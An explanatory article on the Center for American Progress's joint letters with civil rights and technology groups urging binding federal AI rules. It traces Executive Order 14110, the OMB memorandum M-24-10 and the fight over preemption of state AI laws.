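# The Center for American Progress's joint letters with civil society groups on AI policy

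## The groups, their joint letters and the rules they tried to change

The Center for American Progress (CAP) is a progressive policy institute in Washington, D.C. John Podesta, Bill Clinton's former White House chief of staff, founded it in 2003 as a Democratic counterpart to conservative institutes such as the Heritage Foundation. CAP does some of its work on artificial intelligence (AI) through joint letters, in which it and other civil society groups sign a shared request to the White House, a federal agency or Congress.

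In their 2023 and 2024 letters, the groups wanted President Biden, whose administration was sympathetic, to put rules on the government's own use of AI. From 2025 they mostly tried to stop Congress and the Trump administration from blocking AI laws that states had passed. CAP's ties to Democratic administrations are relevant to the earlier letters. Neera Tanden, who led CAP before joining the Biden White House and leads it again now, was the president's domestic policy adviser when the groups copied her on their August 2023 letter.

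### CAP and CAP Action Fund

The Center for American Progress and the Center for American Progress Action Fund share an address and many staff, but they are legally and financially separate because of the tax code. In *About Us*, the Center calls itself a nonpartisan policy institute and says it neither supports nor opposes candidates. The Action Fund's own *About Us* uses almost the same wording but adds "and advocacy organization".

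CAP is a 501(c)(3), the tax status for charitable and educational organizations. Its donors can deduct their gifts, but lobbying cannot be a substantial part of its activities, and it must stay out of election campaigns. CAP Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization. Gifts to it are generally not deductible, but it can lobby without limit to further its purpose, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) allows lobbying to be its only activity. It can also take some part in campaigns, as long as that is not its main activity. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a Congressional Research Service guide, writes that a group eligible for either status will generally choose based on whether it values deductible gifts or political freedom more. As sister organizations, CAP and CAP Action Fund have both advantages between them.

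The default test sets no fixed threshold for "substantial" lobbying and depends on each organization's circumstances. A charity can instead choose a test based on its spending. Under that test, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity may spend 20 percent of its first $500,000 on lobbying and a decreasing share of each additional portion, up to $1 million a year. CAP spent about $48.3 million in 2024, so its limit would be $1 million, or roughly 2 percent of its spending. It could use only $250,000 of that for appeals to the general public. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess and can lose its tax exemption if it does so repeatedly.

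For the letters, though, the definition of lobbying matters more than the amount. The IRS counts attempts to influence legislation, such as bills, resolutions and ballot measures, but not attempts to influence actions by executive and administrative bodies. The Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on advocacy law, says a 501(c)(3) can therefore do as much advocacy as it wants on regulations and executive orders. A letter asking senators to vote down a bill uses up some of CAP's lobbying allowance, but a letter asking the president for an executive order does not.

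CAP itself signed the 2023 letter to the White House, while CAP Action Fund signed two of the 2025 letters against federal bans on state AI laws. The tax rules could explain the change in signatory but did not require it, since CAP may lobby Congress within its limit. CAP can also publish research on a question that Congress is debating. Chung lists nonpartisan analysis among the activities that may fall outside the definition of lobbying.

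### The usual partners

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, founded in 1950, is the broadest of CAP's partners, with more than 240 national organizations in its coalition. It is a 501(c)(4) and says in *About Us* that it has coordinated national lobbying for every major civil rights law since 1957. In September 2023, it and its education fund opened a Center for Civil Rights and Technology.

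The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is more specialized. It has worked on civil rights and civil liberties online since 1994, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2024). Charity Navigator lists it as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit in *The Center for Democracy & Technology*.

Public Citizen is a consumer advocacy group that started in 1971 and takes no corporate or government money. Like CAP, it has a two-part structure. According to its *About Us* page, its foundation's board oversees research and public education, and a second board oversees lobbying and organizing.

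Demand Progress runs online campaigns and lobbies on corporate power and surveillance. David Segal, then a Rhode Island state lawmaker, and the technologist Aaron Swartz founded it in 2010, and its first success was the defeat of the Stop Online Piracy Act. It is a 501(c)(4) with a sister 501(c)(3). It deliberately builds coalitions across party lines, which is useful in a fight over a Republican bill.

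The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, is the only one of the five groups that works solely on AI. It is a 501(c)(3) policy research institute that refuses corporate donations, including those from the technology companies it studies.

### The AI Bill of Rights

The groups did not have to invent their demands in 2023, because the White House had already published most of them. On October 4, 2022, after a year of consultation, the president's science office released the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). It contains five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights or their access to important services:

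- Safe and effective systems. Developers consult the people a system will affect, test it before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections. Designers use representative data, watch for data that stand in for race or sex, and check whether the system treats some groups worse than others without justification.
- Data privacy. A system collects only the data it needs, and people have a say in how others use data about them.
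- Notice and explanation. People know that an automated system is in use and can find out how it contributed to a decision about them.
- Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback. People can opt out where that is appropriate, and can reach a person able to put a mistake right.

The civil rights groups pressed hardest for the second principle. A well-known example involves COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. In 2016, ProPublica reporters found that the software had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. A judge who relied on the score when setting bail would have wrongly held such defendants about twice as often if they were Black.

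The company behind COMPAS rejected the charge of bias, arguing that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both races. Both sides' figures were correct. When two groups have different rates of recorded reoffending, an imperfect score that is equally predictive for both will generally produce unequal rates of false alarms. An agency applying the principle therefore has to decide which kind of inequality counts as unjustified, because the word "discrimination" alone does not specify this. The groups nonetheless cited ProPublica's article in August 2023 as evidence of the harm that biased systems do in law enforcement and the courts.

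The Blueprint's weakness was that no agency had to follow it. *The White House Releases “Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights”* (National Law Review, 2022) cites a disclaimer in which the science office called the document a "non-binding" white paper and not a statement of government policy.

### What an order, a memorandum and a framework bind

Three other kinds of document could give such principles more force, or seem to.

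An executive order is a written command from the president to the executive branch. Departments and agencies must obey it if it rests on powers that the Constitution or a statute gives the president. In 2023 it was unclear whether orders bound independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, and presidents usually encouraged them to follow an order instead of commanding them. Orders mostly don't bind private companies or state governments directly, but agencies can write an order's requirements into contracts and grants, so that a software vendor or a police department has to comply to receive federal funds. The next president can revoke an order by signing a new one.

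A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and management, tells the heads of departments and agencies how to carry out a law or an order. Like the law or order, it binds them, usually in far more practical detail, with deadlines, named officials and lists of exceptions. M-24-10, the March 2024 memorandum on federal use of AI, is one example. It affects vendors only through what agencies then require of them. OMB can replace its own memoranda, and does so when administrations change.

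The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for any organization that builds or uses AI. The framework describes how to assign responsibility for risks and how to identify, measure and manage them. Each organization decides how much risk is acceptable, so a company could follow the whole framework in good faith and still release a system that the Blueprint's principles would rule out.

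In 2023, CAP and eight other groups wanted an executive order that would make the five principles binding on agencies, contractors and grantees. In *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*, which the Leadership Conference published, they argued that OMB guidance alone would not be enough and that compliance with the NIST framework was no substitute for an order. They also wanted the guidance and compliance with the framework, but under an order in which the president would make the principles policy. OMB would tell agencies how to apply each one.

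Even in the strongest version of the demand, "binding" has a limited meaning. Orders and memoranda normally include a clause denying the public any right to sue over a breach, so if an agency ignores one, enforcement is up to the White House. Only Congress could have given the principles the force of a statute, and the demand was not addressed to it.

### Preemption and moratoriums, floors and ceilings

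The later letters deal with the relationship between federal and state law. Under the Constitution's supremacy clause, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which is called preemption. In this debate, a moratorium is a ban on passing or enforcing state AI laws for a fixed period.

Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a CAP report, distinguishes preemption from a moratorium. Preemption replaces state law with federal law. A moratorium suspends the states' authority for some years but leaves their laws on the books, and Congress need not supply any federal standard in the meantime. In practice the two overlap. A moratorium that applies directly to every state relies on the same supremacy clause, and Alvarez accepts that the one Congress considered in 2025 would have worked much like broad preemption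 while it lasted. A moratorium that is only a condition of federal funding differs from both because a state can turn the money down.

Where Congress does set a standard, the next issue is whether states may exceed it. Suppose a federal law required employers to tell job applicants when software has screened them, and a state also required a yearly test of the software for bias. If the federal law were a floor, employers in that state would have to do both, but if it were a ceiling, it would override the state's testing rule and employers would only have to give the notice.

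CAP wants federal AI standards to set a minimum that states can exceed, and its report offers the Clean Air Act as a model of this approach. The Act is a mixed example, because its rules for new cars make stronger state standards depend on federal permission, which can be withdrawn. It forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars, except for California, which needs a federal waiver. Other states may then copy California's rules, and more than a dozen did. Alvarez notes that the waiver behind California's recent programs is now gone.

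The argument for a ceiling is that a company selling one product nationwide could follow one set of rules instead of fifty. Small firms have complained about the cost of keeping up with different state laws. Alvarez concedes that the worry may have some basis, but argues that the largest companies would gain at least as much from preemption. Two recent federal privacy bills offered a compromise that would have overridden some state privacy laws and kept others, such as civil rights protections, but neither became law.

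### What a joint letter is, and what a signature means

These documents, which people tend to call "letters", come about in different ways, and how much a signature means varies among them.

Some of the letters come from a few main organizations. The August 2023 letter to the White House had nine signers and listed three contacts, from CAP, the Leadership Conference and CDT. CAP's press release the same day, *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden To Protect Public*, included statements from all three. This is a fair sign that they led the effort, though it doesn't prove who drafted the letter. In a group this small, each signer has a real chance to change the text.

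A mass sign-on letter is instead written by one group or a handful of them and sent out with a deadline. Most organizations invited to sign can only accept or decline the text. The letter's influence comes from the number and variety of its signers. A hundred signatures show wide agreement on a short demand, but very little about how much any one signer cares.

Joint regulatory comments respond to an agency's published draft. They tend to be long and technical, because it is useful to go through the draft and propose different wording. They are also the easiest to check afterwards, since anyone can compare the draft, the comment and the final text. But a change that matches a request may have had another cause, as other commenters often ask for the same thing.

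Merged lists combine requests from many organizations in one document. A signer may have contributed two items and have no strong view on the other twenty, so the list is not a reliable guide to each signer's own program.

In all four cases, a signature shows that an organization agreed to sign a particular text at a particular time. CAP Action Fund's signature does not count as that of its sister organization, CAP. A coalition's signature does not count as that of each member either. The NAACP, for example, belongs to the Leadership Conference but signed the August 2023 letter separately. Publications under an individual's name are weaker evidence of an organization's position. *Our Tech, Our Future*, by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, is a set of essays by outside experts and one staff member of the Leadership Conference's technology center. The center published it with a notice that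 the opinions were the authors' own.

A missing signature is harder to interpret. The group may have disagreed with the text, missed the deadline, sent its own letter, left the matter to its sister organization, or never been invited. Demand Progress and the AI Now Institute did not sign the August 2023 letter, but that does not show what they thought of it.

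## The 2023 letters asking for a binding executive order

Adam Conner, CAP's vice president for technology policy, had made most of the groups' requests before there was a joint letter. In *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a CAP report of April 25, Conner (2023) called on Biden to immediately sign an order putting the Blueprint into effect. Technology leaders had recently called for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems. Conner thought a pause was unlikely because companies had business reasons to keep going. He also thought it would not help without a plan of action, and he proposed the Blueprint as that plan.

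Under Conner's proposal, each agency would apply the Blueprint to the AI it bought and used, and would send a plan for doing so to a new White House council within 90 days. Agencies and contractors would also assess their AI tools under the NIST framework and publish summaries. The joint letter of August 3 included all of this and cited Conner's report in a footnote. Its one large change was to extend the Blueprint to contractors, whom Conner had asked to use only the NIST framework, and to anyone receiving a federal grant.

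The letters also left out several things Conner had wanted: a national plan for job losses, an inquiry into competition in the AI market, ways to track the chips used to train large models, and a review of "potentially existential threats" such as runaway artificial general intelligence. The remaining request was mainly about the government's own use of AI, which may have made it easier for nine organizations to sign.

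### The August letter

The White House announced on May 4 that OMB would draft guidance on federal use of AI, and on July 21 that it was developing an executive order. By August, the groups no longer had to persuade it to issue an order, so the Center for American Progress (2023) and its eight co-signers wrote about what the order should contain.

The main demand was a binding Blueprint with deadlines. Agencies would have to submit plans within 90 days of the order and finish the work within a year, and a White House council on AI or a similar body would coordinate them. The requirements would apply to every part of the government, including law enforcement and national security. A city police department that used a federal grant to buy an automated system would have to ensure the system complied.

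Agencies already published AI use case inventories under a 2020 order from President Trump's first term. The groups wanted these inventories to be easier to read, to include enough information for the public to judge whether a system followed the Blueprint, and to come with a yearly report on each agency's progress. They also wanted agencies and contractors to practice data minimization, collecting only the data needed to provide a product or service. They took this standard from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that had failed to pass in the previous Congress.

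The groups wanted the government to use an AI system only if it was "shown to be effective, safe, and nondiscriminatory". Agencies would therefore need evidence before they used a system. For example, an agency that wanted software to flag suspicious benefit claims would first need evidence that the software finds real fraud and does not wrongly flag some groups more than others without justification. It could not just switch the software on and investigate if claimants complained. Agencies would also have to turn off any system already in use that failed the same test.

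The groups treated bias as a kind of malfunction, calling biased systems "broken and not fit for purpose". This turned a civil rights demand into a demand that the government buy software that works. The groups listed the evidence they wanted, including independent impact assessments and testing for disparities before and after launch, but they did not say how much disparity is too much, the question at the center of the COMPAS dispute.

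The letters gave few reasons for insisting on an executive order in addition to OMB guidance and compliance with the NIST framework. One practical worry would be that, without an order, OMB might adopt only some of the Blueprint's practices. The letters' only criticism of the NIST framework was that following it could not replace a "people-first, rights-respecting approach".

Asking agencies to follow both the Blueprint and the NIST framework assumed the two were compatible. According to Bloomberg Law's *New AI Framework Offers Guide on Bias, IP, Data Privacy Risks*, Frank Lucas and James Comer, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, had complained that the documents conflicted on the definition of AI and on what makes a system trustworthy. Alondra Nelson, then deputy director of the White House science office, replied that the documents complemented each other.

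### The September letter and its echo in Congress

On September 5, the Center for American Progress (2023) and its partners sent a shorter letter with many more signers. The list has 63 entries, but the Missouri Voter Protection Coalition appears to be on it twice, once as "MOVPC", which would make 62 groups. All nine August signers signed again, and Demand Progress joined them, but the AI Now Institute did not. The new signers included three large unions (the American Federation of Teachers, the Communications Workers of America and the Service Employees International Union) and consumer groups such as Consumer Action. The National Urban League, which had sent the White House its own letter on August 8, also signed.

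The groups added antitrust law to the existing laws they wanted agencies to enforce. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, was one of the new signers, but it may not have asked for the addition. The groups dropped the council and the inventories from their demands and kept the binding Blueprint, the rule against exemptions, both deadlines and data minimization. They also became firmer about OMB, writing that they "would not consider it sufficient" for the White House merely to include the Blueprint in OMB's guidance.

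Five senators and eleven House members, all Democrats, repeated the main demand on October 11. Their letter, which the Office of Senator Markey (2023) published, cited the September letter and its "more than 60" signers. Senator Ed Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and their colleagues were more specific than the groups about purchasing. Before an agency bought a service that relied on an algorithm, the vendor would have to complete an independent assessment of its effects. They were less demanding about exemptions. They noted that the Blueprint did not apply to law enforcement or national security, and asked for its principles to cover those areas "wherever possible". They were also willing to have the Blueprint included in a later order if this one left it out.

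As one example, the lawmakers cited a Black woman whom police wrongly arrested for robbery and carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after a false facial recognition match. They called it the sixth known wrongful arrest of a Black person in the United States caused by such an error. A rule for grantees could have covered facial recognition software that a police department bought with federal money.

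### CAP's ties to the White House

CAP was writing to people it knew well. Neera Tanden led it from 2011 to 2021, according to the Center for American Progress's *CAP's Patrick Gaspard Congratulates Neera Tanden on Her Appointment as Director*. The White House (2023) named Tanden domestic policy adviser on May 5, ten days after Conner proposed the Domestic Policy Council as a co-chair of the new AI council. Gaspard, then running CAP, welcomed the choice, remarking that in Washington "personnel often equals policy". Both joint letters copied Tanden, but they also copied the chief of staff, the national security adviser and the OMB director, whom any group lobbying on this subject might have copied.

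Nelson is more closely connected to the substance of the letters, having led the development of the Blueprint at the White House before becoming a fellow at CAP. Nelson's April 11, 2023 column for CAP, *AI Is Having a Moment*, urged policymakers to act on the Blueprint and disclosed the earlier government job in an author's note. Conner quoted the column two weeks later and thanked Nelson in the acknowledgments. CAP was therefore asking the White House to give force to a document whose development one of its own fellows had led.

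These ties probably helped CAP get its letters read, but they are not evidence that Tanden or anyone else acted on the letters. People who have worked together may favor the same policy without any lobbying.

### The objection from business

Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made the main case against a binding Blueprint in Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023). Crenshaw said it would not help American competitiveness and would contradict the White House, which had presented the Blueprint as nonbinding at its launch. The Chamber also told Axios that the requirements would be too burdensome, and hard to enforce without guidance on how to implement them.

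The complaint about the White House changing its position is the most persuasive of these. Companies have less reason to fight over the wording of a voluntary document, so consulting them on one is a poor substitute for consulting them on a rule. In any case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had already objected in its *Letter to Director Prabhakar* that the process behind the Blueprint "was not stakeholder driven".

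The groups do not seem to have answered Crenshaw directly, but their letters contain most of a reply. The groups said the science office had consulted for a year, including with industry. They asked for conditions on what the government uses, buys and funds, and a buyer may insist that a product works. They also wanted OMB to write detailed instructions, which would address the complaint about missing guidance.

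The remaining complaint, about the broken promise, concerns contractors. The groups wanted the order to apply to them immediately, so companies that sold to the government would have faced obligations based on a text they had been told was voluntary. The groups also expected the effects to extend beyond federal suppliers. Alexandra Givens, CDT's president, said in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public from Harms* that the government's use of AI would serve as a model for the private sector.

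Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation had objected to the Blueprint itself, arguing in ITIF's *6 Reactions to the White House's AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that laws against discrimination and unlawful surveillance already applied to algorithms, so Americans needed no new ones. CAP agreed that existing laws applied, and Conner had asked agencies to make more use of their existing powers. But people usually invoke such laws after they are harmed, and the groups wanted agencies to check a system for problems before using it.

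### What Executive Order 14110 did

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance with required minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These practices would draw on the Blueprint and the NIST framework and, where appropriate, include checks for discrimination, notice to the public, continuous monitoring and human review of adverse decisions.

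The groups got an executive order, but it worked through OMB's guidance, and the Blueprint was a source for that guidance rather than government policy itself. This was close to the arrangement they had called insufficient in September.

| What the groups asked for | What the order did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint binding on agencies | Required safeguards based partly on the Blueprint, for uses affecting rights or safety. Did not cover independent regulators | Partly met |
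| Binding on contractors | Told OMB to recommend how agencies should apply the safeguards to AI they buy, and to develop a way to align contracts with its guidance | Partly met |
| Binding on grantees | Set no general condition on grants. Called for a plan and guidance on AI in state and local benefit programs | Not met |
| No exemption for law enforcement | Gave no blanket exemption from OMB's safeguards, but asked only for a report and recommended practices on AI in criminal justice | Partly met |
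| No exemption for national security | Kept national security systems out of OMB's guidance and left them to a separate memorandum | Not met |
| Agency plans in 90 days, full implementation in a year | Set neither deadline | Not met |
| White House AI council (August only) | Created one | Met |
| Fuller use case inventories (August only) | Told OMB to issue yearly instructions and, as appropriate, expand reporting on how agencies manage risks | Partly met |
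| New regulations, and enforcement of civil rights and antitrust law (antitrust in September only) | Told agencies to coordinate on civil rights and promote competition, mostly through guidance and existing powers. Encouraged independent regulators to consider new rules | Partly met |
| Data minimization | Ordered reviews of the personal data agencies buy and of their privacy assessments, but set no minimization standard | Not met |

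The only demand that Biden met in full was the one for a council, which the groups had dropped by September. The order had no general rule requiring that systems be shown to be effective, safe and nondiscriminatory before use. Biden discouraged agencies from imposing broad bans on generative AI and directed them instead to limit access to particular services according to their risks.

CAP nonetheless welcomed the order, saying in a statement on the day of the signing that it included many of the principles CAP had been calling for since April. Nelson praised the administration for using the full range of its authority and added that some protections, including those for privacy, would have to come from Congress. This assessment was generous by the standard of the September letter. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, by contrast, warned in the institute's *Biden touts safety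 in AI order that gives feds more control* that the administration seemed ready to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime".

### Whether the letters made the difference

The White House had its own reasons for much of what matched the letters. It had written the Blueprint and had announced both the OMB guidance and the order before the first joint letter arrived. Congress had also required some of the same things in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which the inventory provision and part of the provision on contracts carry out. Others were also pressing for action, including the National Urban League and members of the government's own AI advisory committee.

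CAP's influence could have come earlier, since Conner's report appeared before either announcement. The council is the most likely example of that influence, but Conner had modeled the idea on existing Biden White House councils, and Biden gave the chair to the deputy chief of staff for policy, not to the three offices Conner had suggested.

The groups failed where they asked for the most, on grantees, national security, the deadlines and data minimization, which is further evidence against a large effect. Linking the letters to a particular provision would take a draft that changed after a letter arrived, or an official's account of why it changed. The evidence that they influenced Congress is stronger, because Markey and the other lawmakers cited the September letter in support of their own letter.

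Conner had chosen an executive order because the president could act faster than Congress, but the next president could undo it just as quickly. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 and replaced it with "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", according to Glover's *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI*. Biden's order had lasted less than fifteen months, and ending it removed the legal basis for the White House AI Council.

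## Joint comments on the rules for federal agencies' use of AI

The groups had said that OMB guidance alone would not be enough, but after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, most of their demands depended on that guidance. OMB published a draft on November 1, 2023, two days after the signing, and gave the public until December 5 to comment (OMB 2023). CAP and its partners proposed new wording for some of the draft's provisions, so anyone can compare their requests with the final text.

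### How the draft worked

OMB's director, Shalanda Young, addressed the draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2023), to the heads of departments and agencies. She told them to review each use of AI and decide whether it was rights-impacting or safety-impacting. A use was rights-impacting if the AI's output served as a basis for a decision with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if the AI could meaningfully affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

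Young listed 11 groups of purposes that OMB would presume to be safety-impacting, such as running dams or moving vehicles, and 11 that it would presume to be rights-impacting, such as forecasting crime, screening tenants and deciding asylum cases. An agency's Chief AI Officer, a post that Biden's order required, could decide that a listed use did not meet the relevant definition, but had to complete a documented risk assessment first and report to OMB.

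Agencies had to follow eight minimum practices for both classes of AI, and another six if the AI was rights-impacting. For example, detecting fraud was on the rights-impacting list, so an agency that wanted to use software to flag suspicious benefit claims would first write an impact assessment, test the software in realistic conditions, and get the results reviewed by an office that had not helped build it. The agency would also look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and consult the people affected. Where practicable, it would tell claimants when the software had influenced a denial. Claimants could ask for a human to reconsider. Once the software was running, the agency would keep monitoring it and repeat the testing at least once a year.

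An agency that had not done this by August 1, 2024 would have to stop using the software, unless OMB granted more time or the Chief AI Officer waived a practice. To grant a waiver, the officer would have to find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is looser, since an agency may regard many of its operations as critical.

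Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices, and the draft did not apply at all to AI in national security systems.

### The December comments

On December 5, the Center for American Progress (2023) and 20 other groups, including Public Citizen and Public Knowledge, sent OMB a joint comment. *CAP Highlights Strengths and Needed Clarifications in Comments to OMB AI Guidance* says that CAP wrote it, so it was probably closer to a sign-on letter than to a text negotiated by all 21 groups. The signers included the three large unions from the September letter, the American Association of People with Disabilities, and environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth. The Leadership Conference and CDT, which had worked with CAP on the August letter, sent their own comments.

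On the same day, CAP also sent a longer comment under its own name, giving much of the reasoning behind the shared requests (Center for American Progress, 2023).

The groups thought the draft carried out three of the Blueprint's five principles, and they wanted the other two, data privacy, and notice and explanation, added to the minimum practices. The draft let agencies notify the public about a system mainly through their AI use case inventories. CAP objected that people would have to know the inventory existed and then search a large PDF or spreadsheet for the right system. It wanted agencies to notify people in real time, with a link to that system's entry. On privacy, CAP again proposed the data minimization standard from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act.

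The groups also wanted the rights-impacting list to include union activity and effects on people with disabilities. CAP complained that discussions of AI and disability too often cover only accessibility, although disabled people can also be harmed when software screens tenants, job applicants or benefit claims.

They asked agencies to publish every waiver and every decision that a listed use was not really rights-impacting or safety-impacting. CAP called the power to make such decisions a potential loophole that could exempt "vast swathes of AI". It wanted a way to appeal the Chief AI Officer's decisions to the deputy secretary, an agency's second-ranking official.

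Their most ambitious request was to bar agencies from buying surveillance or management software that harms workers, and to require agencies to reach an agreement with workers and their unions before buying and deploying AI. That second requirement goes well beyond consultation, because a union could have blocked a purchase by refusing to agree.

In their last main request, the groups asked OMB to require federal guidance before agencies widely switched on generative AI features in office software. Microsoft and Google had announced that they would add these features to software that nearly every agency already had. The draft's purchasing advice on generative AI dealt with new contracts, so an agency could have acquired a chatbot through a software update without buying anything.

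### Where CAP's priorities differed

In January 2024, nine groups combined the main requests from their separate comments into one list, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum on Advancing Governance, Innovation*. They credited each request to the groups that had made it, with page numbers, so the list is a better guide than most to what each signer wanted.

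Eight of the nine groups, including CAP, wanted tighter rules for waivers and exceptions. Data & Society, a research institute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) made the same request on data privacy as CAP. Only CAP asked for guidance on generative AI in office software. It was also the only group to ask OMB to revive a rule from Trump's first term that required agencies to report their legal powers to regulate AI.

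Other groups asked for things that CAP did not:

- The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Brennan Center for Justice, EPIC and the Legal Defense Fund wanted OMB to reconsider the exceptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems. They were also concerned about systems that serve both national security and ordinary purposes.
- EPIC wanted OMB to prohibit some uses outright, including emotion recognition, social scoring, and facial recognition that compares one face with many.
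- The Brennan Center wanted an oversight body outside the agencies, modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

CAP's absence from the national security request is the most surprising, because both of its 2023 letters opposed such an exemption. CAP did not raise the issue again in either of the comments it wrote in December. Biden's order had already excluded national security systems from OMB's guidance, so CAP may have thought OMB had nothing left to decide.

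CAP and EPIC differed on how to prohibit uses of AI. CAP accepted the draft's case-by-case approach and tried to make it stricter. For instance, it wanted agencies to reject any system that failed any part of its impact assessment. EPIC wanted OMB to prohibit certain uses before any agency assessment.

### The union request, from draft to final text

One item on the draft's list covered AI that determines the terms and conditions of employment, including hiring, pay, performance management, time-on-task tracking and electronic workplace surveillance. Both December comments asked OMB to add "collective bargaining, workplace organizing, union membership, or concerted activity". Concerted activity is the legal term for employees acting together over pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union. In the January list, the groups combined this request with others on immigration and public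 housing, and credited all three to CAP and CDT together.

On March 28, Young (2024) issued M-24-10, the final version of *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. She rewrote the employment item but used none of the four phrases. She added decisions on reasonable accommodation (adjustments for employees with disabilities) and recommendations for disciplinary action, and removed virtual reality training programs.

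OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a response to the 208 submissions, gave the factors OMB considered when deciding what to add to the lists. These included whether a federal agency was likely to use AI in the proposed way, whether the use was specific enough, and whether the draft already covered it. OMB did not explain which of these factors decided the union request.

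The last factor is a plausible reason, because workplace surveillance stayed on the list. An agency that used AI to search employees' messages for talk of a union would still have to presume that the AI was rights-impacting. But if the agency used AI to predict from staffing records which of its offices were likely to organize, it could argue that this was not surveillance. It could also argue that the general definition did not apply, because the final version covers only decisions about a specific individual or entity. The groups' wording would have settled whether this use was rights-impacting.

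Labor groups got some new language elsewhere. Young reminded agencies to meet any existing collective bargaining obligations when they introduced AI, and listed federal employees and their unions among those an agency may have to consult about a rights-impacting system. But agencies did not have to reach an agreement with workers before buying AI. OMB left some of the other labor requests to guidance the Labor Department was preparing for employers.

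### What else changed in M-24-10

The table compares five more of the December requests with Young's final text.

| What the groups asked for | What M-24-10 did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice and explanation | Required "reasonable and timely notice" to people who use a service that relies on the AI and are likely to feel its effects. Required explanations only where another rule already did | Partly met |
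| Data privacy | Added no data minimization standard to the minimum practices | Not met |
| A separate list item for disability | Added none, but put reasonable accommodation and protective actions for disabled people into existing items | Partly met |
| Publication of waivers and exemption decisions | Required a public summary of each, with its justification, where law and policy allowed. Officers had to recertify them every year | Mostly met |
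| Guidance before agencies switch on generative AI in office software | Told agencies to establish adequate safeguards for generative AI, but did not make them wait for federal guidance | Not met |

The final text gave the groups slightly less on explanations than the draft had. In the draft, Young had strongly encouraged agencies to explain decisions to the people affected, but the final text only required agencies to meet their existing obligations.

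The rule on publishing waivers was a real gain, but CAP shared it with many others. OMB said it made the change in response to commenters who thought Chief AI Officers had too much discretion, including some who wanted to abolish waivers. OMB did not adopt CAP's proposal that the deputy secretary review waivers. Under M-24-10, the officer who granted waivers was also responsible for promoting the benefits of AI within the agency and to the public. Publishing the waivers exposes this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

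Two small changes brought the memorandum closer to the groups' 2023 demand for evidence before use. The draft had required agencies to show through testing that a system would work, and to consult affected groups, only "to the extent practicable". Young deleted that phrase from both requirements. Data & Society had asked her to delete it from the consultation requirement.

Another change, however, narrowed the definition of rights-impacting AI. In the draft, the AI's output had to be "a basis" for a decision, but in the final version it had to be "a principal basis". Some commenters had complained that the original definitions would cover innocuous uses. If a caseworker weighed a fraud score along with several other facts, the agency could now say that the score was not a principal basis for a denial. Fraud detection stayed on the list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting, but the Chief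 AI Officer could use the narrower definition to set the presumption aside.

The commenters included companies such as Google and OpenAI. According to OMB, some commenters warned that documenting all the training data behind a large system would be infeasible and could expose trade secrets. OMB thought summaries would meet this concern, but it kept the data requirements because flawed training data affects how a system performs. It also moved the deadline for the minimum practices to December 1, 2024, after many commenters said August was too soon.

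MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the final memorandum differed little from the draft. Most of what the groups praised in M-24-10 was in the draft before they wrote to OMB, which limits how much of it can be credited to their December comments.

### The exceptions that remained

CAP and its closest partners welcomed the memorandum. In a statement for CAP, Alondra Nelson said Biden had turned the Blueprint "into a foundation". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *OMB Guidance Is Major Milestone in Advancing Equitable, Civil Rights Informed Future* (2024) called it an important step for civil rights. Public Citizen's *New Guidance for Government AI Use Includes Critical Protections for Civil Rights* particularly welcomed the requirement that agencies consult racial and ethnic minorities. EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal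 AI Use* (2024) was more cautious, since the memorandum's effect would depend on how agencies implemented it.

The civil liberties groups were more critical. The ACLU praised the range of uses on the lists and the new openness about waivers, but argued that exceptions for national security and law enforcement significantly weakened the protections. It also noted that state agencies could still misuse AI while receiving federal funds. The Brennan Center (2024) warned that agencies had "expansive discretion" to waive the minimum practices or otherwise opt out.

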